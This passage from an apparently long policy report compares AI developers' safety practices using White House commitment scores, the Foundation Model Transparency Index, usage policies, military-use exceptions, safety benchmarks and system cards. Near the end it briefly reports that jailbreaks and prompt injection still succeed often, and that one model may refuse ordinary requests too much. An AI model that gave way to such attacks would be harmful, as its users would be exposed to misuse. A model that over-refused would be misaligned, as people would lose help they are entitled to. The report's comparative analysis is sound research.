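Forum members and the other companies both scored higher on product practices than on process practices, as trading-up theory predicts. But Forum members scored higher on process practices than the other companies did on product practices, and the gap between the groups was larger for process (50 percentage points) than for product (32). Forum members also earned every point for weight security except those Palantir received by default. Process practices were therefore concentrated in a few companies, as the cost explanation predicts if expensive practices appear first at the largest developers. This concentration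 also fits the firm-strategy explanation, since the five members that earned points for weight security all have valuable AI systems to protect.

The Forum may have contributed to its members' scores, since it published technical reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. But the scores don't show whether the Forum helped or whether the companies that joined would have scored well anyway. Amazon and Meta joined only in May 2024, seven months before the cut-off. All six members had also signed the commitments in the first round, and first-round companies averaged 69.0 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for those that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already suited the commitments better, because even the September group had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Signing early did not guarantee a high score, since Inflection,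 the only first-round signatory outside the Forum, scored 36.7 percent, the same as Adobe and Stability AI.

### Bug bounties and forums

The visibility explanation fits bug bounties poorly. Bounties reward outsiders for finding flaws, and they attract reports only if people know about them, so a company that runs one has good reason to say so. Silence about bounties is therefore stronger evidence that the practice is missing than silence about weight security is. Yet companies earned only 34.4 percent of the points for bounties, and eight earned none. Wang and colleagues found these low scores surprising for the same reason.

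The scoring makes adoption of bounty programmes look lower than it was. Companies could earn one point for establishing a bounty, contest or prize and another for adding AI systems to an existing programme. Google and Meta covered AI under programmes they already had, so each earned one point of two. Inflection started a pilot but had no older programme to extend, so it also earned one. Eight of the 16 companies earned at least one point. That is still far below the near-universal reporting of capabilities and inappropriate uses, even though outsiders can easily check both kinds of practice.

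Some of those bounties were also narrow. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported the views of Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work. He argued that the commitment's wording was so vague that a bounty could exclude many problems with models and still arguably comply. The programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta did not cover jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) or help with misuse. Transformer also reported that OpenAI's bounty excluded issues with its models, whereas Wang and colleagues described the programme as covering such issues and gave OpenAI both points. The two assessments cannot both be right unless the programme changed between them.

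Information sharing is a problem for a simple version of trading-up theory. It is company conduct that no customer could detect in a chatbot's answers, yet all 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards. Each qualified by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Far fewer companies met the indicators that required them to share something. Nine shared non-public safety information with other companies, and seven belonged to a forum that shared sensitive information about risks. Only Anthropic and OpenAI shared such information with the government, under agreements that let the institute examine their models directly.

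This decline suggests that, within a single process practice, companies are less likely to take the steps that demand more of them. Joining a consortium commits a company to little and lets it appear cooperative, while giving a government access to a model takes staff time and could reveal something embarrassing. The product-process distinction does not explain the difference, because both are on the process side.

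### The limits of public documents from one date

The method favours product practices because public reporting was the only commitment that required publication. A company that published nothing had broken that commitment, but it might have had excellent weight security and good reason not to disclose it. Even so, at least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that other companies could disclose more without revealing much sensitive information.

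It is also hard to tell from public documents how well companies carry out a practice. OpenAI earned full marks for red-teaming, largely because of what it published about o1. Transformer cited a *Washington Post* report that the company had rushed internal testing of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into a single week. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports, which kept the comparison fair but left out such evidence. The same limit applies to Google and Meta, which scored zero for reporting the results of adversarial testing. Both described their testing methods, but outsiders could not tell what they had found.

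The averages also depend on which companies are included, because several signatories, such as Palantir and Adobe, are not frontier developers. The six Forum members are a closer match for a question about frontier developers than all 16 signatories. They averaged 87 percent on product practices and 68 percent on process practices. Product practices scored higher, as the distinction predicts, but the gap of 19 percentage points is much smaller than the 37-point gap among the other companies.

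All the scores are for the end of 2024, so they cannot measure convergence or show what the commitments changed. Some practices also predated the commitments. OpenAI had announced its bug bounty in April 2023, three months before it signed, and Meta earned two points for climate and education programmes that dated from 2022. Wang and colleagues scored no companies that had stayed out of the commitments, such as Mistral or xAI, so they could not compare members with non-members as King and Lenox could.

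## What the Foundation Model Transparency Index shows about product and process disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has three editions, from October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025, while the White House scores cover only one date. A team centred on Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) produces the index. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks, and they include all frontier models.

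Each edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators of whether a developer has disclosed something about its flagship model or its own practices. The latest edition, which Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, sorts them into three domains:

- Upstream (34 indicators) covers the resources that go into building a model, mainly training data and compute, or computing power.
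- Model (30 indicators) covers the model's properties, capabilities, risks and release.
- Downstream (36 indicators) covers distribution, usage policies, monitoring after release and effects on society.

The index's upstream indicators seem to correspond to the process side of the trading-up prediction, and its downstream indicators to the product side. If so, upstream scores should be lower and more uneven than downstream scores.

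Developers earn points on the index for disclosing their practices, whether or not those practices are good. For example, one upstream indicator normally requires a developer to report the pay, location and labour protections of the people who produce training data, but a developer that discloses that it does not know also earns the point. EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, made a related objection to the first edition, arguing that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product, not how transparent its model is.

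### The 2025 scores by domain

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer wrote their own reports for the index. The researchers compiled reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI from public documents. Two team members scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 89.4 percent. Companies could then correct or add to their disclosures, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

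In the table, the shares and coefficients of variation are new calculations from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Domain | Average score | Average as share of available points | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as share of available points | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 9.2 of 34 | 27% | 9.9 | 29% | 1.08 |
| Model | 13.8 of 30 | 46% | 6.2 | 21% | 0.45 |
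| Downstream | 17.8 of 36 | 49% | 8.8 | 24% | 0.49 |

Companies disclosed much less about upstream matters than downstream ones. They also varied more in their upstream disclosure, but how much more depends on the measure. The coefficient of variation was more than twice as high for upstream disclosure as for downstream disclosure, while the standard deviation, as a share of available points, was only about a fifth higher. Most of the gap in the coefficient of variation comes from dividing by a low upstream average, as with weight security in the White House scores.

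IBM accounts for the rest of the difference in spread. It earned all 34 upstream points, while the median company earned six and Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Without IBM, the upstream average falls to 21 percent of available points, with a standard deviation of 20 or 21 percentage points. The downstream average is 46 percent, with a standard deviation of 22 points. The other 12 companies therefore disclosed less upstream than downstream, but their upstream scores were no more uneven in points. The coefficient of variation, which divides the standard deviation by the average, would still be about twice as high for upstream.

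IBM is also a poor guide to frontier developers. It was scored on a Granite model, and it said its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build. Wan and colleagues note that developers were most secretive about compute for the models that outsiders believe used the most compute.

### Which subjects companies disclose

Average scores differ widely between subjects within the same domain. The next table gives the published averages for 11 of the index's subdomains. The standard deviations and the averages for five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) were calculated for this report from the company scores. Microsoft, the sixth member, declined to take part in the index.

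| Subdomain | Domain | Average, 13 companies | Standard deviation, percentage points | Average, five Forum members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream mitigations | Downstream | 75% | 32 | 96% |
| Acceptable use policy | Downstream | 69% | 15 | 72% |
| Release | Model | 69% | 17 | 70% |
| Model behaviour policy | Downstream | 67% | 28 | 80% |
| Post-deployment monitoring | Downstream | 43% | 34 | 51% |
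| Model information | Model | 38% | 39 | 20% |
| Risks | Model | 32% | 30 | 40% |
| Data acquisition | Upstream | 31% | 32 | 23% |
| Compute | Upstream | 26% | 34 | 9% |
| Usage data | Downstream | 25% | 32 | 20% |
| Data properties | Upstream | 15% | 27 | 4% |

Downstream mitigations include protections against adversarial attacks, guidance for businesses that build on the model, and ways to detect machine-generated content. They have the highest average score, but companies' scores varied about as much as they did on compute. Seven companies earned every point and DeepSeek earned none. Acceptable use policies were common and fairly uniform, so they come closest to what trading-up theory predicts for a product practice.

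Even there, published rules account for much of the high average. Every company disclosed who may use its model and for what. Those two indicators account for 26 of the 45 points that companies earned for acceptable use policies. Companies earned 49 percent of the available points on the other three indicators, which cover how a company enforces its policy, how often it does so, and whether the policy varies by region. Two indicators that every company met, a change log and terms of use, also raise the release average.

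The contrast between subjects is sharper among Forum members than in the whole group. They earned 24 of 25 points for downstream mitigations but 4 of 45 for compute and 1 of 25 for data properties. Their total scores were close together, from 31 for Meta to 46 for Anthropic. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses.

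### Upstream disclosure as a stand-in for process

The upstream domain arguably counts as process. Its indicators include carbon emissions from training and the working conditions of people who label data, both of which are process by Scharpf's test.

But the upstream domain has little to do with the process practices that matter for AI safety. Twenty of its 34 indicators concern data and nine concern compute. The rest cover training methods, code, cost and the organisation chart. None covers weight security, rules for internal deployment or a pledge to pause. A developer could secure its weights, restrict risky internal uses and still score almost nothing in this domain.

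The weight theft indicator, which is in the model domain, covers whether companies disclose their measures to prevent the copying or unauthorised release of a model's weights. Eight of the 13 companies earned it, or 62 percent, which is more than twice the upstream average. Seven disclosed risk thresholds, which define when a risk is too high for normal use or release, so they are relevant to pause commitments.

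The mitigation scores imply that AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer earned the weight-theft point. Of the five companies that didn't, three (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) release the weights of their flagship model. Among the eight companies with closed flagship models, only Midjourney and xAI failed to earn the point.

This is a much better result than in the White House study, where only five of 16 companies earned any points for weight security. The companies and criteria differ, so the two figures do not measure a trend. Wan and colleagues attribute the better result to the index itself, because some companies first disclosed their measures when the researchers asked. That supports the suspicion that low scores in the White House study partly reflected nondisclosure rather than weak security.

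Some downstream indicators are also about process. Three cover accountability: a body that reviews models before deployment, protection for whistleblowers, and commitments to governments. Subtracting the other subdomains from the downstream total leaves 21 of 39 points for these three, or 54 percent, which is well above the upstream average but below the best product subdomains.

Upstream scores were low for reasons, including litigation and competition, that have little to do with whether a rule governs product or process. A company that describes its training data may help copyright holders sue it, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. In its answers in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google declined to give its training compute because the figure could help competitors work out its methods. It withheld the model's cost as confidential business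 information, and said it did not detail its training data for security reasons, since attackers might try to corrupt the data. Anthropic repeatedly cited competitive advantage and intellectual property in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, an explanation Wan and colleagues counted for 27 of the 100 indicators.

Companies have the same motives to withhold facts about the product and its customers. Size and architecture are properties of the model, but Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on model information. Scores for usage data, such as how many people use a model and for what, averaged 25 percent, about the same as for compute. Commercial sensitivity explains these low scores better than the product-process distinction does.

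The way the researchers gathered information also affected upstream scores more than model or downstream scores. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points overall, against 25 for the rest. On 59 percent of upstream indicators, only companies that had written their own report earned a point. The same was true of 17 percent of model indicators and 22 percent of downstream indicators. Part of the difference may reflect a real gap in transparency, since companies that decline to write a report may be more secretive anyway. On six indicators that depend on something already public, such as open weights or a change log, companies with their own reports earned 4.6 points on average and the others 3.5.

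The law may now be leading developers to disclose some upstream information. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which is a process rule tied to selling a product in Europe. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 lists between 10,000 and 1 million hours of video. Google (2026) used a form with the same ranges for Gemini. A range that wide would not earn the index's point for data size, which requires a figure precise to one significant digit. The law has produced more disclosure than companies offered voluntarily, but much less than the index's criteria require.

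### Scores from 2023 to 2025

The average score on the index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. These averages are hard to compare because the researchers changed their methods in 2024 and most of their indicators in 2025. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), nonetheless presented the drop from 2024 to 2025 as a fall in transparency.

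The first two editions used the same 100 indicators. For the first, Stanford CRFM relied on what ten developers had made public by 15 September 2023. For the second, 14 developers submitted reports, which could include information they had not previously published. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and they attribute much of the 21-point rise in the average score to these disclosures. Stanford CRFM (2024) reported that all eight developers in both editions improved their scores.

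*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that scores rose by six or seven points in each of the three domains. If upstream stood for process and downstream for product, trading-up theory would predict a larger gain downstream. This comparison, the only one over time with constant indicators, shows no such difference, but it is weak evidence because the new reporting method may have raised upstream scores in particular.

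*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) said that later versions would adjust the indicators as the field changed. In 2025 the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, derived 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. Many became stricter. A developer could previously earn a point for clearly describing several capabilities, even if the description was incomplete, but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Under the new criteria, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI received no point for describing how it acquired data, even though it said that its training data came from the public internet, outside partners, users and human trainers.

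Participation also fell. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74 percent of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30 percent did in 2025. Four companies new to the index (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 points and lowered the overall average.

Following the same companies over time removes that last problem. The next table gives their average scores, with standard deviations in brackets. These are new calculations, except for the averages for all companies. The 2024 figures are ranges because Stanford CRFM says only that AI21 Labs' score later fell by less than ten points.

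| Companies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in that edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Nine companies in both 2024 and 2025 | – | 54–55 (8–10) | 49 (23) |
| Six companies in all three editions | 36 (14) | 53–54 (9–11) | 43 (11) |

The average for the nine companies fell by five or six points, not 17, and even that fall reflects both stricter criteria and changes in what companies disclosed. Whether companies diverged depends on which companies and years one compares. The nine companies' scores spread out a great deal, with IBM rising from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. But the six companies with scores from all three years ended slightly closer together than they began, because Amazon and AI21 Labs had started far behind and caught up.

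The largest falls were not concentrated on the process side either. Meta and Mistral lost 66 points between them, and 23 of those (35 percent) were in the upstream domain, which has 34 percent of the indicators. Meta's largest loss was in the model domain.

Some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before, and changes in the criteria cannot explain this. AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data, and OpenAI no longer named its compute provider. Companies also withdrew information about the product side. Meta had listed the behaviours it restricted in Llama 2 but published no such list for Llama 4. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how reviewers and automated classifiers enforced its usage policy, with penalties up to a ban, but its card for o3 had much less on enforcement.

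## Usage policies, content safeguards and system cards compared in practice

Disclosure scores don't measure how strict a practice is, so high scores for product practices could mean that companies' practices became similar or only that companies published the same kinds of document. Telling which is true requires comparing what the policies ban, how models respond to harmful requests and what system cards report.

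### What usage policies ban

Usage policies were among the most uniform subjects in the 2025 Transparency Index, but their texts differ a great deal. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) examined 30 developers' policies line by line, as they stood in April 2024. It lists 127 distinct uses that at least one developer prohibited and shows which developers prohibited each.

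Among the 30 usage policies Klyman compared, Anthropic's banned 69 uses, Cohere's and OpenAI's 46 each, and Meta's 44. The policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi banned six. The average was about 22. Most policies explicitly banned misinformation and harassment (26 each), but only seven listed weapons, and Google's did not. These counts somewhat exaggerate the differences, because Klyman treated two bans as the same only if their wording nearly matched, and all 30 policies also prohibited illegal content, which covers many uses that a short policy does not list.

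Klyman then calculated the share of the 127 uses on which each pair of developers' policies matched, meaning that both banned the use or neither did. Counting shared absences can mislead, as Holzinger found with environmental policies. The Technology Innovation Institute banned six uses and the developer Together banned seven, so they would match on at least 114 of the 127 uses, or 90 percent, even if they had no ban in common. The measure is more informative for long policies. Anthropic's policy matched Cohere's on less than 60 percent of uses, which, given the lengths of the two lists, means that at most 32 of Cohere's 46 bans also appeared in Anthropic's policy.

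Developers with similar policies had often taken the text from the same source. Baidu and DeepSeek both drew on Chinese content rules, and more than 3,000 models on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face carried Meta's Llama 2 licence, including its bans on certain uses.

Some models had no usage policy, and Klyman gives seven examples, including models from Alibaba, Microsoft and xAI. Mistral restricted what customers of its own service could do, but let anyone download its Mixtral model under a licence without such restrictions. Writing a second set of terms costs an AI developer almost nothing, whereas a second version of an engine is expensive for a carmaker. So even if a large market required strict terms, a developer would have little reason to apply them everywhere.

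Western governments did not require strict terms. The EU AI Act obliges developers to disclose their usage policies, and the White House commitments included reporting inappropriate uses, but neither specified what developers had to ban or required them to enforce a ban. Developers also had their own reasons to write a policy, though not to match one another's. More than 40 of the 127 bans concern content that may be illegal, and Klyman links these bans to developers' wish to limit their liability. In addition, 16 of the 30 policies forbade customers to build a competing service.

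Enforcement is harder to compare. Klyman found that developers rarely explained how they enforced their policies, and that those who release weights have few ways to see what users do. Anthropic has since reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). The company bans accounts for breaking any of its terms, including its rules on which countries it serves, so the total does not show how often it acted on harmful use.

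By 2024, usage policies had spread widely, but their content had not converged. Klyman's count covers a single date, so evidence of later change has to come from individual policies. The clearest change is in their rules on military use.

### The retreat from bans on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned weapons development and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that a rewritten policy kept a ban on developing or using weapons but dropped the broader phrase. OpenAI said it wanted a clearer policy that allowed some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that the new wording put legality ahead of safety.

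Three other developers also loosened their restrictions. The table relies mainly on the timeline in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of companies' safety practices by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

| Company | Earlier restriction | Change | Limits that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usage policy banned military use and weapons development | Dropped the ban on military use in January 2024 | Ban on developing or using weapons; in 2026, contract terms against domestic surveillance |
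| Anthropic | General usage policy applied to government agencies | Made exceptions for foreign intelligence analysis in mid-2024 | No mass domestic surveillance and no fully autonomous weapons |
| Meta | Licence banned military use and espionage | Exempted the US government, its contractors and four allies in November 2024, and more allies in September 2025 | Ban for other users |
| Google | Company principles ruled out weapons and some surveillance | Removed that section in February 2025 | Public statement against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight |

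OpenAI changed the terms for every customer. Meta and Anthropic kept their general bans and made exceptions for chosen governments. When Anthropic announced its exceptions, it said selected agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but its bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious hacking still applied to them. Google amended its statement of principles rather than its customer terms, which had not named weapons.

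A count of bans like Klyman's would miss part of this retreat, because some companies made exceptions instead of changing their general terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still prohibits ordinary users from designing weapons or using its products for battlefield management. But it lets the company adapt the restrictions by contract to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate.

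By mid-2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Mistral was also seeking defence work. The four companies in the table had loosened their terms on whether to serve armed forces at all, converging towards competitors with fewer restrictions.

The companies did not converge on the remaining limits. In February 2026 Anthropic refused a contract that would have allowed the Pentagon any lawful use of its models, insisting on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Two days later OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks, and after public criticism it added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never given an American company, and ordered its commanders to remove Anthropic's products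 within 180 days.

Trading-up theory predicts that a large market will make product rules stricter, but here a large customer used its buying power to loosen one. The pressure works much like market access, since the seller must accept the buyer's conditions or lose the business, but its effect is the reverse of the California effect. Firm strategy explains the retreat more easily, because a company has reason to drop a restriction once the business it gives up becomes valuable enough. The companies also gave reasons of principle. Google's executives, for example, argued that democracies should lead in AI for national security.

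Rules on political content changed in a similar way, on a smaller scale. Klyman found that nine younger companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, restricted uses such as campaigning and lobbying, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not. In 2025 Anthropic narrowed its rule to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters, which brought its policy closer to those of the larger companies.

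### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The strength of content safeguards is easier to measure than the strictness of a policy because anyone with access to a model can test its safeguards. The AI Safety Index collects several such tests, though its grades also reflect other evidence. Its fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

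The institute's staff gathered company documents, benchmark results and press reports up to 3 June 2026. They also surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts, most of them academics, then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best. The experts used written descriptions of each grade, so every company could in principle have passed or failed. They chose how much weight to give each indicator. A company's domain grade is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall grade is the average across domains.

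An index grade is therefore an informed judgment that outsiders cannot trace to particular indicators. The "current harms" domain has nine indicators. Four are collections of safety benchmarks, and the others cover protection against users retraining a model to remove its safeguards, watermarking, user privacy, the company's record of serious incidents, and military use. The institute added the last two in this edition, so a company's grade could differ from the previous edition even if its safeguards did not change.

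The next table shows the current harms grades alongside four of the benchmark results for models on sale in the first half of 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. HELM Safety combines five tests of harmful output and bias. AIR-Bench measures the share of 5,694 improper requests that a model refuses. For both, 1 is a perfect score. The last two columns, where lower is better, come from the Center for AI Safety, an American research group.

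| Company | Current harms grade | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | Hazardous virology questions | Attacks on AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 0.96 | 0.86 | 42 | 45 |
| OpenAI | C | 0.97 | 0.93 | 84 | 42 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 0.87 | 0.77 | 100 | 68 |
| Alibaba | C- | 0.98 | 0.86 | 100 | – |
| Z.ai | C- | 0.81 | 0.94 | 98 | 76 |
| DeepSeek | D- | 0.80 | 0.78 | 100 | 91 |
| Meta | D- | – | – | – | – |
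| xAI | F | 0.87 | 0.77 | 44 | 90 |
| Mistral | F | 0.67 | 0.40 | 100 | 91 |

Companies' grades often don't match their benchmark scores. Alibaba had the best HELM Safety score but earned a C-. xAI matched Google on both HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, yet Google earned a C and xAI an F. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real people, including minors. The spread of grades, from B- to F, is therefore a poor measure of how much the models' safeguards differ.

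Google's averages should also be treated with caution. Its HELM Safety average of 0.87 leaves out a zero on a social bias test, which may reflect a failed test run. Including the zero would lower the average to 0.70. Its AIR-Bench average is lower than its score in each of the benchmark's four categories, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

### How far safeguards differ

Models differ less in how they handle plainly harmful requests than in how well they resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around their safeguards. On SimpleSafetyTests, a component of HELM Safety that uses plainly harmful requests, the eight companies with results scored between 0.81 and 1.00. On HarmBench, another component, which tests resistance to jailbreaks, scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.99. The standard deviation, calculated for this report from these scores, is 6 percentage points on SimpleSafetyTests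 and 17 on HarmBench.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found the same pattern with different tests. Most frontier models almost never produced prohibited content in response to ordinary harmful requests, though DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so 11.67 percent of the time. The gaps between models widened sharply under attack, while Anthropic's Claude models resisted the attacks consistently.

Other comparisons also find that safeguards vary in strength, but they differ on how much. *DeepSight* (2026) tested 14 models for severe risks such as strategic deception and found an overall spread of about 13 percentage points. No model came first on more than two of its dimensions, so a model's rank on one kind of safety is a poor guide to its rank on the others. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compared ten models and found that they had similar capabilities, but their robustness to repeated attacks ranged from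 0.15 to 0.52, where 1 is best. That comparison is only illustrative, because it mixes results from different test methods and estimates 13 of its 70 basic figures.

Even the leading companies differ in how their models handle dangerous virology questions. The Center for AI Safety asked models expert-level questions that specialists had judged too dangerous to answer. The figures appear to be the percentage of questions a model did not refuse, since lower is better. On that reading, Anthropic's model answered 42 percent and OpenAI's 84 percent, while those from Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral answered nearly all. xAI has an F for current harms, but its model had the second-lowest figure, at 44 percent.

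More refusals do not always mean a better safeguard. Z.ai had the highest score on AIR-Bench but the lowest, 0.46, on XSTest, a test of whether a model balances caution with helpfulness, so its model may refuse too much. Developers choose different trade-offs between safety and usefulness. According to the firm-strategy explanation, that choice should depend on what their customers want.

These figures come from a few months in 2026, so they show how far apart the models were but not whether the gap had narrowed since 2023. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence on how the average level changed for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Developers' own figures for models released between April 2024 and July 2025 show that these attacks became less successful, but attackers given ten attempts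 still succeeded about half the time.

Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI strengthened their protections in 2025, after they could not rule out through testing that new models might help someone make biological weapons. If the strongest companies improve fastest, safety improves without practices becoming more alike across the industry.

Releasing a model's weights also changes which safeguards a developer can use. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai publish the weights of their most capable models, and the Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in them. The other six companies in the index keep the weights of their best models private. Developers that keep weights private can add filters and monitor users after release, but those that publish them must build protection into the model itself.

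Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this makes open models harder to misuse, especially for complex tasks such as developing weapons. It may work less well against simpler abilities, such as writing offensive text, and training datasets are so large that developers cannot easily be sure they have removed everything harmful. Developers also have a commercial reason not to remove a dangerous ability, because doing so can make a model less useful. For example, customers value strong coding skills, but attackers could use the same skills to break into computer systems.

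Trading up could have happened with watermarking but mostly did not. China requires labels on AI-generated text, so Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai apply them. Google also marks text, using its own system. The index found no text watermarking at Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, and OpenAI had developed a method but not adopted it. The Chinese rule may have had little influence on these companies because several of them do little business in China.

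Frontier models now normally include refusals and filters, and most refuse the same obvious requests. However, the strength of these safeguards against determined misuse still varies. Trading-up theory would have predicted more uniformity, because outsiders can test safeguards so easily.

### Which models had a system card at launch

The record on publishing system cards worsened in 2025, at least among companies that had promised to publish them. The table covers selected major releases.

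| Model | Release | System card or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | At launch |
| Claude 3 (Anthropic) | March 2024 | At launch |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Technical paper, but no reported tests of biological or chemical risk |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025, as a preview | Late: six pages after three weeks, longer report in late June |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | Brief card |
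| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | At launch |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | None at launch; card in August |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | At launch |

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview and claimed that it beat competitors on industry benchmarks, but published no card at the time. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with Google's public commitments, which included explaining how governments and other outsiders took part in assessing its models. Google would not say whether it had given the model to American or British government testers. The six-page card it later published also contained little about outside testing.

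In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that testers including the UK AI Security Institute had examined Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The lawmakers wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, which would have meant the March preview needed a card.

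OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since the company's reasoning models outperformed it on many benchmarks, and therefore needed no safety report. The White House commitment applied only to major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, which gave OpenAI's position some support. Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller report once per model family. Both companies continued to publish safety reports but decided for themselves which releases needed one.

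xAI had not signed the White House commitments but had made the Seoul ones. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found no published safety testing for Grok 4 or its predecessors. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. xAI had earlier released a "model card" for Grok-1, which Klyman quotes, describing what the model was for. The name of a document is therefore weak evidence of what it contains.

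These lapses are a problem for the visibility explanation as well as trading-up theory. Outsiders can see within hours that a card is missing, and journalists and politicians complained promptly. Their criticism may have led Google and xAI to publish sooner, but the prospect of it did not make them publish on time. By late 2025 all five leading American developers had published cards for recent models, so the practice had spread among them even though publication had become less punctual.

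### What the cards contain

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) reviewed the documents for Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. All five discussed safety but emphasized different topics. OpenAI reported tests by several outside groups, along with biological, cybersecurity and deception risks. Anthropic covered the risks of models acting on their own and research into their internal workings. xAI concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, and Meta discussed its environmental footprint and community governance.

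There is no standard format either. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in a larger sample of 100 model cards from Hugging Face, most of them from outside the leading companies. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of those names.

They also scored the documentation of 50 models for completeness. Software searched for public information on each subject, and three language models voted on whether it was detailed, superficial or absent. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80 percent, while smaller providers scored between 40 and 65 percent. The largest gaps were in deception, where the 50 models together lost 148 of 200 possible points, hallucinations (124) and child safety (116).

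Companies with similar scores for completeness can differ widely in the quality of their testing. xAI scored about as well as Anthropic in Mamirov and colleagues' study, but in the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic earned a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, including no data on whether its models could carry out AI research. The two studies cover different models and dates, so the comparison is only suggestive.

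Tests for dangerous capabilities show this most clearly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what companies had reported on biological and chemical risks by mid-2025. Anthropic described more than ten evaluations of Claude Opus 4 over 16 pages of its system card, with human and AI baselines. Google gave moderate detail for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek reported nothing for R1. A year later, reviewers found so little to examine from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai that they gave each an F for risk assessment.

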